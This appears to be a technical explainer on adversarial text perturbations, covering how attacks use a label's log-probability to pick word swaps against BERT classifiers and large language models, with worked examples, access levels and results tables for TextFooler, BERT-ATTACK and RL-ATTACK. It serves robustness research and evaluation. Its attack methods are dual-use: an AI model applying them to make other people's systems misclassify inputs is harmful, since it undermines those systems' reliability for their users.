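# Choosing adversarial perturbations by label log-probability, and the model access this requires

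## What is the probability of a label in a language model?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that leaves the correct answer unchanged but makes a machine-learning model get it wrong. According to a survey by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers studied such inputs in spam filters from 2004 and, after 2013, in image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to see can cause a wrong classification. Changes to text are visible, so in language the perturbation is often a swapped word or a misspelling. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example, in which a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an early language model, rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% probability and "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100%.

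A sentence has many possible rewordings, and most do no harm. A common way to find one that does is to track the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, called the label, and keep the changes that lower it. A classifier such as one built on BERT outputs a probability for each class directly. The large language models now in general use predict text one piece at a time, so testers have to calculate a label's probability from those predictions.

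### From scores to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in that vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

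Here $x$ is the text so far, $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, and $V$ is the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's is about ten times as likely. The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so a label loses probability if another token's logit rises and its own stays the same.

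Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

To classify text with a language model, the tester writes a prompt so that the next token should be the answer. For sentiment, the prompt lists the permitted words and asks for one of them. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google tutorial, uses the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" with the answers Positive, Negative and Neutral. The sample output gives log-probabilities of −0.0214 for Neutral, −4.8219 for Positive and −5.6293 for Negative, or probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

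For multiple-choice questions, the tester puts a letter before each option and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The letter with the highest probability as the next token counts as the model's choice. This takes only one pass through the model, and nobody has to interpret a written reply.

### A four-option question

Take a question whose correct answer is B, and suppose the model assigns these probabilities at the answer position:

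| Next token | Probability | Log-probability | Renormalised over the four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | −2.996 | 0.053 |
| B (the label) | 0.80 | −0.223 | 0.842 |
| C | 0.08 | −2.526 | 0.084 |
| D | 0.02 | −3.912 | 0.021 |
| all other tokens | 0.05 | | |

The last column gives each option's probability divided by 0.95, the total for the four letters. The log-probability of −0.223 measures how likely the model is to write B at this position, out of everything it could write. The renormalised value, 0.842, is the probability that the model writes B, given that it writes one of the four letters.

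A label's log-probability and its renormalised probability can rank perturbations differently by the damage they do. Suppose one rewording of the question makes the model more likely to start with a word like "The", so that all four letters lose half their probability. B drops to 0.40 and its log-probability to −0.916, but its renormalised probability is still 0.842. Suppose a second rewording moves 0.30 from B to C. B's log-probability falls only to −0.693, but its renormalised probability falls to 0.526, and C is close to overtaking it. A tester who compares letters should worry about the second rewording, but one who scores the text that the model writes must also consider the first, because a reply that starts with "The" may go on to give any answer.

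Renormalising is common in current work. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of models' preferences for particular option letters, applies softmax to the letters alone. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) takes the 20 most likely tokens returned by a provider's interface, keeps only the option letters and rescales their probabilities.

How much the choice between raw and renormalised probability matters depends on how much probability the answer letters held to begin with. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed both for five small open models on five benchmarks with five prompt styles each, then measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Switching from the raw to the renormalised probability moved that error by 0.149 on average, and in one case from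 0.891 to 0.066. The shifts were largest with prompts that included three worked examples (0.247 on average), where probability often spread over the letters in those examples. Prompts that changed the answer format or asked for step-by-step reasoning had the next largest shifts (0.173), and there probability often went to the opening words of the reasoning. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, also report the total probability on the valid answers. On questions about drawing coloured marbles, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B put 0.38 of its probability on the valid colours and the instruction-tuned version put 0.80. When the total is as low as 0.30, they consider it unclear whether the model's split between the valid colours reflects the numbers in the question.

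The first token of a reply can also be a letter without being the model's answer. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. They start the model's reply with a fixed phrase announcing the answer, so that a letter comes next. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, this raised the measured accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 72.1%, but that of Qwen-2-7B only from 68.9% to 69.1%. Gemma could evidently answer many of the questions without the added phrase, but its first token did not show this.

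The same applies to a model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five models to think step by step and then scored the first character of the reply. Average accuracy on a science benchmark fell from 0.796 to 0.142, and they recovered most of the loss by searching the same text for the final answer. Such a model's label probability has to come from the position after the trace, and it depends on what that trace contains.

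### Long labels and variant spellings

Many labels take more than one token. The probability of the whole label is then the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, which means that the log-probabilities add:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

A label's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each at most zero, so an extra token can never raise it. Ding (2026) uses this plain sum in *JET*, a system for choosing among fixed answers, and warns that wording and token length affect the result. The benchmark paper *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) divides the sum by the number of tokens instead. The two rules can favour different labels. Suppose "entailment" splits into two tokens with probabilities 0.30 and 0.95, while "neutral" is a single token with probability 0.40. The plain sum favours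 "neutral" (−0.916 against −1.255), while the average favours "entailment" (−0.628 against −0.916). Only the plain sum is the log-probability that the model writes that exact answer, so it is the natural one to track when the label stays the same and the question changes.

Ding also warns that renormalising whole answers can hide how unlikely they were. Candidates with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 become 0.75 and 0.25, and a reader who sees only the 0.75 would not know that the model had a 6% chance of writing that answer.

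Variant spellings are the opposite problem, because several tokens carry one label. "B", " B" with a leading space and "b" are separate entries in the vocabulary, each with its own logit. In the example above, suppose that the 0.05 on all other tokens includes 0.03 on " B" and 0.01 on "b". The label probability is then 0.80 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.84, with a log-probability of −0.174. The sum must be over probabilities, since adding the log-probabilities of "B" and " B" would give the logarithm of their product, 0.024, which is not the label's probability. Lovering and colleagues summed the probabilities for every answer, counting "red", "Red" and both words with a leading space as one. A tester who plans to renormalise must also sum the variants of each wrong option.

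*Mind the Gap* (2025) shows that the leading space in a label can affect measured accuracy. Some evaluators put the space after "Answer:" into the prompt and read the probability of "D", while others leave it out and read " D". The second convention gave higher accuracy for all 15 models on MMLU, by up to 2.5 percentage points, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On another benchmark, the same Qwen model gained more than 11 points. A perturbation near the end of the prompt can also shift probability from "B" to " B", and a tester who reads only "B" will record a drop although the answer is the same.

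When the labels are words, synonyms as well as spelling variants can split a label's probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem, using the example of "computer" and "PC", which divide the probability of one idea between them. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change which option wins if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the four-option example, the outside probability is 0.05 and the gap is 0.72, so B wins however the 0.05 is divided, and accuracy is unaffected. The split still matters to someone measuring small changes in the label probability, because a missing 0.03 can be larger than the effect of swapping a word.

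### What counts as a perturbation

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial example as a changed input $x_{adv}$ that meets the attack's goal and satisfies every constraint $C_1, \ldots, C_n$. The model must get the original input $x$ right, and each constraint compares $x_{adv}$ with $x$ and returns yes or no.

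An attack is usually either untargeted, succeeding when the model gives any wrong answer, or targeted, succeeding only when the model gives one wrong answer chosen in advance. In the four-option example, an untargeted attack would probably succeed most easily by making the model answer C, because B is only 10 times as probable as C. An attack targeted at D has to overcome a 40-fold difference.

The constraints fall into four groups, which Morris and colleagues illustrate with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the constraint on grammar. The constraint on overlap limits the number of altered characters, which rules out a line full of misspellings. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but looks tampered with, so it breaks the constraint on suspicion.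 Which constraints apply depends on the case. Preserving meaning generally preserves the label, but replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English.

Automatic checks have missed many violations of these constraints. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the changes made by two well-known word-swapping attacks preserved meaning. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 they considered a reasonable pass mark. When they tightened the constraints to match human judgement, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the constraints used.

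### Three levels of access

Which probabilities a tester can see depends on the model. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the tester can see every logit at every position and compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in the model's internal representation of each token. *Mind the Gap* tested only open-weight models because it needed the logits of all next tokens, and providers of closed models, which users reach only through a service, do not supply them.

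Soft-label access gives an attacker the model's probabilities or scores for the answers and nothing else about the model. Some providers of closed models offer a version of this by returning log-probabilities for some tokens, though which providers do this changes over time. According to *LBA* (2026), most attacks of this type use the scores to rank the input words by importance and alter the important ones first.

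Hard-label access returns only the answer. The tester in the example can't distinguish "B" at 0.80 from "B" at 0.45, so a perturbation has no visible effect until the answer changes. *PivotAttack* (2026) calls this the most restrictive setting and also the most realistic.

Terms for model access vary. NIST classes both score-based and decision-based attacks as "black-box". *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) calls soft-label access "grey-box" and reserves "black-box" for hard-label access. An attack described as "black-box" may therefore need the model's scores or only its predicted labels.

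### Measuring the result

Three figures describe how an attack went. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model still answers correctly afterwards. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turned wrong; it skips inputs that the model already got wrong, since there is nothing left to break. In symbols:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{N_{\text{failed}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{N_{\text{successful}}}{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{skipped}}}$$

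where $N_{\text{failed}}$ counts the correct answers that survived the attack. Formento and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to sort into positive and negative. The model got 90.56% right at first and 72.69% under attack, a loss of 17.87 points. Divided by 90.56, that is a success rate of 19.73%. On 500 sentences it comes to about 453 correct answers, of which the attack turned 89.

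Accuracy under attack depends on both the model's robustness and its accuracy before the attack. On AG-News, a news topic classification dataset, the same attack left the same model with 43.06% accuracy. This is far below 72.69%, partly because the model started at only 61.62%. The attack's success rate there was 30.74%.

The third figure, the number of queries (requests to the model), is easy to misread. On SST-2, Formento and colleagues' attack used 21.81 queries per input on average, against 11.11 for the rival SSPAttack. Counting only the inputs where the attack succeeded, it used fewer than SSPAttack, 25.60 against 82.95. SSPAttack gives up after three or four queries on most inputs and uses many more on the few where it succeeds. Dividing the average over all inputs by the success rate gives a rough number of queries per wrong answer, about 110 for Formento and colleagues' attack and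 114 for SSPAttack.

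## How does an attack use the label probability to choose a perturbation?

A tester who wants to turn a right answer into a wrong one can't try every permitted change. For a text of $W$ words with $T$ possible substitutes for each, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions in *Searching for a Search Method*. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 quadrillion. Almost all attacks therefore build up a change one word at a time. Until the answer becomes wrong, they need a way to tell whether the change so far has brought the model closer to a wrong answer, and the label probability gives them one.

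### The objective

Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered versions of the input $x$ that meet all the constraints, and let $y$ be the label. The attack looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x' \in S(x)} \log P(y \mid x')$$

In practice, an attack doesn't need to find the lowest possible label probability, because it can stop at the first altered text that the model answers wrongly. Yoo and colleagues use the score $1 - P(y \mid x')$, which rises as the label probability falls. For a single input, minimising the probability or log-probability selects the same candidate as maximising this score, because each is a monotonic function of the others. The choice of scale matters when an attack adds up results over many inputs, as it does in training.

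Instead of minimising the label's log-probability alone, an attack can minimise the gap between it and the log-probability of the most likely wrong answer. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) ran all their attacks with both objectives and found no difference. But their two tasks had only two and three possible answers, and with two answers the gap depends only on the label probability, so both objectives must select the same perturbation. With four options, they can select different ones. For example, one rewording of a question might lower the label B to 0.50 and spread the rest roughly evenly over the other letters, while another lowers B to 0.52 and raises C to 0.42. Minimising the label probability selects the first rewording, whereas minimising the gap selects the second, which has nearly made the model answer C.

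For a targeted attack, the tester raises the log-probability of the chosen wrong answer instead.

### The search, step by step

The usual search developed through two attacks on BERT classifiers. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) replaced TextFooler's synonym list with BERT's own suggestions in *BERT-ATTACK*. Ranking words by their effect on the score is a slightly older idea, and Yoo and colleagues credit one version to a 2018 paper.

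TextFooler first measures how much the model relies on each word. It deletes one word at a time, queries the model, records how far the label probability falls, and restores the word before deleting the next. For example, BERT rated the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with probability 0.99. Suppose the probability is 0.62 without "Perfect", 0.97 without "performance" and 0.98 without "actor". The drops are 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01, so "Perfect" ranks first. TextFooler uses the shortened sentences, which are often ungrammatical, only to rank the words, not as adversarial examples.

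If a deletion changes the model's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the new answer's probability to the drop in the label's. With $F_Y$ for the label's probability, $\bar{Y}$ for the new answer and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ for the text without word $w_i$, the importance of the word is

$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if the answer stays } Y \\ \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big) & \text{if it becomes } \bar{Y} \end{cases}$$

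If removing "Perfect" had lowered the positive probability to 0.30, the word's importance would be 1.38, the sum of that 0.69 drop and the 0.69 rise in the negative probability.

The attack next removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because changing them tends to break the grammar. For each remaining word, in order of importance, it collects up to 50 synonyms using word vectors, which place words of similar meaning near each other, and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. It discards synonyms that have a different part of speech or that make the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original, as measured by a separate sentence-encoding model. These filters run on the tester's own computer, so they use no queries, but they let through some substitutes that change the meaning.

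The model under test then scores each surviving candidate. If any of them produces a wrong answer, TextFooler returns the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate with the lowest label probability, if that probability is lower than before, and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the answer is still correct at the end of the list.

The four-option question from the previous section shows why the probabilities matter. The label B starts at 0.80, and three candidates for the most important word survive the filters:

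| Candidate | Label probability | Log-probability | Drop from 0.80 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original question | 0.80 | −0.223 | | B |
| substitute 1 | 0.74 | −0.301 | 0.06 | B |
| substitute 2 | 0.61 | −0.494 | 0.19 | B |
| substitute 3 | 0.78 | −0.248 | 0.02 | B |

The attack keeps substitute 2, which leaves B at a probability of 0.61, and moves to the next word. Suppose a substitute there lowers B to 0.43 and raises C to 0.46. The model now answers C, so the attack stops after changing two words.

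An attacker who sees only the answers cannot tell the three substitutes apart, because all of them leave the answer at B, which is still right. The attacker could pick one at random, with a one in three chance of choosing substitute 2, but would not find out whether the choice had helped. The attacker would then have the same problem with the next word. Methods for hard-label access usually avoid this problem by starting from a heavily altered text that already gets a wrong answer and working back towards the original.

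### Substitutes from a language model

BERT-ATTACK keeps this structure but changes both halves. To rank the words, it replaces each one with a mask symbol, a placeholder used in BERT's training, instead of deleting it. It then measures the drop in the label's logit instead of its probability. These drops can differ because probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If masking a word lowers the label's logit from 5 to 4 and its only rival's from 2 to 1, the word gets an importance of 1 although the probabilities have not changed. A tester can't work out the raw logit from probabilities alone, so the ranking as Li and colleagues define it needs slightly more than soft-label access, which is enough for TextFooler's ranking by probability.

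BERT-ATTACK finds substitutes with the original BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words. It runs this model once over the unmasked sentence and takes the most likely words at every position. Li and colleagues left the words unmasked because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. The suggestions suit the context better than synonyms from a fixed list, but BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so on sentiment tasks the attack filters out antonyms with a dictionary. In one example, the attack changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", and the classifier no longer labels the sentence as contradicting the claim that all the rooms have balconies.

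The attacks in both papers targeted BERT models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled examples of a single task. IMDB consists of long film reviews, and AG News of short news items. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, each with a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the classifier has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The SNLI figures below are for attacks that changed only the hypothesis.

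| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy before | TextFooler: accuracy after | Queries | Words changed | BERT-ATTACK: accuracy after | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (215) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 1,134 | 6.1% | 11.4% | 454 | 4.4% |
| AG News (43) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 357 | 22.0% | 10.6% | 213 | 15.4% |
| SNLI (8) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 60 | 18.5% | 7.4% | 16 | 12.4% |

BERT-ATTACK used fewer queries on every dataset and changed fewer words. It was less successful on SNLI, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because replacement words chosen from context make less sense when a sentence is very short.

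### Does the order of the words matter?

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking step by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. Accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on MNLI, a more varied set of sentence pairs. Accuracy under attack was 7.9% with the most important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important first.

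Yoo and colleagues found that ranking the words had a much smaller effect in some settings. They let every attack continue through all the words of the text, under the same constraints. On short film reviews, with synonyms from word vectors, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time when they took the words in random order and 17.0% when they ranked them by deletion. On Yelp reviews, which are much longer, with substitutes from a large dictionary called HowNet, the success rates were 72.3% for random order and 91.9% for ranking by deletion.

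The limit on changed words probably explains most of the difference. In Jin and colleagues' test, the attack could change only about as many words as before, so a poor choice used up part of the allowance. Without that limit, an attack on a short sentence eventually gets to every word in any order, though it changes more words when the order is random. With no constraints on the substitutes, Berger and colleagues' attack on film reviews changed 20.2% of the words in random order and 16.4% when it ranked them by deletion.

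Ranking the words takes one query per word before the attack changes anything, so a 215-word review takes 215 queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, looked for methods that use fewer. One existing method removes each half of the text in turn and continues with the half whose removal lowered the label probability more. It finds an influential word in about 16 queries, but on IMDB, against a small relative of BERT, it used 484 queries per successful attack, compared with 425 for word-by-word ranking. It chooses words less well, so the attack has to change more of them, and it has to search again for each one. Belde and colleagues reduced the number of queries to 362, with a success rate of 98%, by first finding the most influential sentence and then narrowing the search within it until the remaining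 piece was short enough to test word by word.

### Greedy search, beam search and random hill-climbing

TextFooler is a ranked greedy search, which fixes the order of the words at the start and never returns to an earlier word. Full greedy search doesn't rank the words. In each round, it tries every substitute for every unchanged word and keeps the best result. Beam search keeps several of the best results after each round and tries to extend all of them in the next. The number it keeps is the beam width, and Morris and colleagues treat greedy search in their TextAttack toolkit as beam search with a width of 1.

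Keeping more than one candidate at each step helps when changes interact. In the worked example, greedy search keeps substitute 2, which gives a label probability of 0.61, and drops substitute 1, which gives 0.74. Suppose the best follow-up to substitute 2 lowers the probability only to 0.52, while substitute 1 combined with another word lowers it to 0.38. A beam search of width 2 would find the combination that greedy search misses, because it keeps both substitutes.

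More thorough searches need more queries. For 20 words with five substitutes each, ranked greedy search needs at most 121 queries: one for the original text, 20 for the ranking and 100 for the substitutes. Full greedy search can need 1,050, and beam search with a width of 8 about 7,700. Most attacks stop well before these limits, but Yoo and colleagues confirmed that the number of queries grows linearly with text length for ranked search and quadratically for full greedy and beam search. On Yelp with HowNet substitutes, ranked search succeeded on 91.9% of reviews with 364 queries each, full greedy search on 93.2% with 3,668, and beam search with a width of 8 on 95.6% with 19,810. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything longer. They also tested particle swarm optimisation, which alters a population of texts in parallel. On average,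 it was 1.2% more successful than beam search with a width of 8 but used about six times as many queries.

Random hill-climbing is simpler than any of these. It goes through the words in random order, picks one permitted substitute at random and makes a single query. If the label probability has fallen, it keeps the change, and otherwise it undoes it. It goes over the text again and again until the answer changes or it reaches a limit. Berger and colleagues compared this method with the others on a BERT film-review classifier, once with strict constraints on meaning and grammar and once with none:

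| Search | Success, strict | Queries | Success, no constraints | Queries | Words changed, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% | 174.9 | 100.0% | 2,504.1 | 8.9% |
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 35.0 | 100.0% | 1,111.5 | 9.2% |
| Ranked greedy (deletion) | 17.0% | 30.2 | 99.8% | 147.5 | 16.4% |
| Random hill-climbing | 17.3% | 15.1 | 98.7% | 15.9 | 37.5% |

Under strict constraints, random hill-climbing did slightly better than ranked greedy search while using half as many queries. Berger and colleagues explain that, at the similarity they required, a word in their vocabulary had on average 0.72 permitted substitutes, so both searches tried much the same substitutions. Hill-climbing also had the advantage of being able to change the same word more than once, unlike the other methods.

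Without constraints, every method succeeded on nearly every review. In reviews averaging 20 words, greedy search changed about two words and hill-climbing between seven and eight. Hill-climbing uses the label probability only to check whether a change is an improvement, and it accepts any improvement. In the worked example, it might draw substitute 3 first and keep it for a drop of 0.02. A method that compares the sizes of the drops needs more queries but fewer changes. A text with fewer changes is more likely to keep its correct answer, so success rates alone understate the benefit of comparing drops.

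### RL-ATTACK: learning which substitutes work

All the attacks described so far start afresh on each input, so they make no use of which replacements have already fooled the model. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the label probability to train an attacker as well as to guide the search. The attacker learns which replacements lower a particular model's confidence.

The attacker is itself a BERT model. For each position in a text, it outputs a probability for each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary, and the attack uses the most likely entries as candidates. Chen and colleagues trained only about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters, all in the last layer, and kept the rest fixed.

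In training, the attacker replaces tokens at a few random positions with tokens drawn from its own probabilities. The model under test scores the text before and after, and the attacker receives a reward equal to the drop in the label probability:

$$r(x', x) = C(y \mid x) - C(y \mid x')$$

Here $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model under test gives to the correct label. In the worked example, the reward would be 0.19 for substitute 2 and 0.02 for substitute 3. The reward would be negative for a change that raised this probability.

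The attacker needs to make rewarding replacements more likely, but it can't compute how the reward depends on its own parameters, because the reward comes from a model whose insides it doesn't see. Policy gradient methods, a family of techniques from reinforcement learning, get around this. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible altered texts, of the attacker's probability of producing each text times its reward. Only the attacker's probabilities depend on its parameters $\theta$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the attacker can estimate the gradient of the whole sum from samples. This amounts to maximising

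$$L_\theta = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \sum_{j \in S(x_i)} r(x_i^{*}, x_i) \, \log A_\theta(t_{ij}^{*} \mid x_i)$$

where $b$ is the number of texts in a training batch, $S(x_i)$ is here the set of changed positions in text $x_i$, $t_{ij}^{*}$ is the token that the attacker drew for position $j$, $x_i^{*}$ is the resulting text, and $A_\theta$ is the attacker's own probability of drawing that token. The log-probability in this formula therefore belongs to the attacker, while the probabilities of the model under test enter only through the reward. With a reward of 0.19, the update pushes up the probability of the drawn token more than nine times as strongly as with a reward of 0.02, other things being equal. A negative reward pushes it down.

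Because training adds up rewards from many texts, the scale used to measure the drop now matters. A fall in the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.89 gives a reward of 0.10, and so does a fall from 0.20 to 0.10. Rewarding the drop in log-probability would instead give 0.11 and 0.69, so training would concentrate on texts where the model already gave the correct label a low probability. Chen and colleagues also tried passing the drop through a function with values between 0 and 1, and multiplying it by the model's original confidence, which favours texts where that confidence was high. Neither was consistently better than the plain drop. The reward could also include a term for keeping the text similar to the original, but they set its weight to zero for the language-inference tests.

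The attack drops each token in turn to find the three whose absence lowers the label probability most, then takes 40 candidate replacements for each from the trained attacker. It tries these one by one, keeps the replacements that lower the label probability most, and stops when the predicted label changes or the queries run out. In one example, BERT predicted with 92% confidence that the hypothesis "Bin Ladin's agenda stood out among those people." followed from its premise. After the attack replaced the full stop with a "g", BERT predicted "neutral" with 58% confidence.

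### The language-inference results

Chen and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on SNLI and on the two test sets of MNLI. The "matched" set has the same kinds of text as the training data, and the "mismatched" set has different kinds. The attacks changed only the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy under attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. In the hard-label row, the bracketed number is the query budget.

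| Method | Access | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | soft-label | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| Same attack, untrained BERT | soft-label | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| TextFooler | soft-label | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.30% (86) |
| BERT-ATTACK | soft-label | 5.73% (16) | 7.90% (19) | 7.00% (24) |
| Four hard-label methods | hard-label | 1.30% (1,000) | 2.90% (1,000) | 1.70% (1,000) |

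RL-ATTACK reduced accuracy to a lower level than any other soft-label attack on all three test sets. On SNLI, it needed less than a quarter of TextFooler's queries. SNLI hypotheses have about eight words, so if the count includes the queries used to rank words, only about five queries were used to try replacements.

On SNLI, the hard-label methods left lower accuracy than RL-ATTACK, 1.30% against 2.03%. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, since the hard-label methods never see a probability and had far larger query budgets. The 0.73-point gap is also small given the 0.54-point standard error of RL-ATTACK's figure. On both MNLI sets, RL-ATTACK left lower accuracy than the hard-label methods. The table suggests that, for these classifiers, using the label probability mainly saved queries, because an attacker without it could still make nearly every answer wrong with enough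 queries.

The row for untrained BERT separates the effect of training from that of the candidates. With BERT's ordinary word suggestions, the same search brought accuracy on SNLI down to 5.73%. Training lowered it by a further 3.7 points, and by 2.1 and 1.3 points on the MNLI sets. These are large relative reductions, but the search and the choice of candidates caused most of the drop in accuracy. The figure of 13 queries leaves out those used in training, which Chen and colleagues consider cheap because they trained against a classifier on their own machines. A tester who pays a provider for every request could spend more on training than on the attack.

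The comparison with the older attacks has other weaknesses. The TextFooler row repeats the numbers from Jin and colleagues' paper, so Chen and colleagues apparently did not rerun TextFooler on their classifiers. For BERT-ATTACK on SNLI, the table gives 5.73%, but Li and colleagues report 7.4%. The table also gives 5.73% for the untrained attacker, which suggests a copying error. With the original number, RL-ATTACK's lead over BERT-ATTACK would be larger.

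The attacks also permitted different changes. TextFooler requires the same part of speech and a minimum similarity, but RL-ATTACK has no explicit rule on grammar, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and it can turn a full stop into a letter. Yoo and colleagues warned in 2020 that a higher success rate can come from looser limits on the permitted changes rather than from a better search. In Jin and colleagues' tests, removing only the similarity filter from TextFooler lowered accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on film reviews, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI.

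Chen and colleagues also report that RL-ATTACK altered 5.1% of the text on SNLI, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. But a successful attack has to change at least one token, which is more than a tenth of an eight-word hypothesis. The 5.1% figure therefore probably includes the premise, while Jin and colleagues appear to count only the hypothesis. If so, the two figures are not comparable.

### From BERT to large language models

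These results show that the label probability guides the search efficiently when the model under test is a BERT classifier, which has about 110 million parameters and does one task. The search uses only one number from the model for each candidate, so the same procedure can be used on any large language model whose label probability the tester can calculate, though the success rates may differ.

Belde and colleagues ran word-by-word ranking with dictionary synonyms against a Llama 3 classifier and smaller models. Against Llama 3, the attack succeeded on 98% of IMDB reviews, using 430 queries per success, and on 67% of AG News items, using 155. Against a small relative of BERT, it succeeded on 99% and 73%, so the newer and much larger model was hardly more robust in this test. But the Llama 3 classifier was 96% accurate on AG News before the attack, compared with 61.62% for the prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct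 that Formento and colleagues attacked. This suggests that Belde and colleagues had fine-tuned their model for the task. If so, the result is weak evidence about the robustness of a general model that receives the question in a prompt.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, come closer to that case. They gave 285 MMLU questions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, read the logits of the four option letters, applied softmax to those four alone and used the resulting probabilities to guide a greedy search. The attacks could change the instruction and the question but not the options. Accuracy fell moderately, and word swaps did more harm than typos. Because the softmax covered only the four letters, the search could not detect a change that moved probability from them to other tokens. The search may therefore have missed some damaging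 changes, since they scored a reply without a valid letter as wrong.

Dubrovsky and colleagues also added the unusual constraint that a change counted only if the model under test got the question wrong and the other two still got it right. They found changes that met this constraint and altered the models' relative ranking, so at least some of the changes the search finds are specific to one model.

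Newer systems may be more robust. *JevAdvBench* (September 2026) reports that classic edits to a single text, such as synonym swaps, barely affect Jev, a model trained with reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. A figure like 2.03% applies to one kind of classifier under one set of permitted changes, so a tester can't assume that the same search would do comparable damage to a current large model.

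## When does a lower label probability reveal a real weakness?

The searches described so far treat every fall in the label probability as progress, but a tester wants to find a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer has not changed. A search can lower the probability a long way without finding one. The model may still give the right answer. If it reasons before answering, the fall may come from the particular reasoning trace it wrote on that run. The altered text may also have a new correct answer, in which case the probability of the old one should fall.

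### Lower probability, same answer

If a model always gives its most likely answer, it stops giving the label only when another answer becomes more likely. That can't happen while the label has more than half the probability. Below half, it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers, so the gap between the label and the most likely other answer, the alternative objective from the previous section, can be the better guide. If one rewording of the four-option question gives the label B a probability of 0.40 and the other letters 0.20 each, while another gives B 0.48 and C 0.50, only the second makes the model answer C, even though it leaves B with a higher probability.

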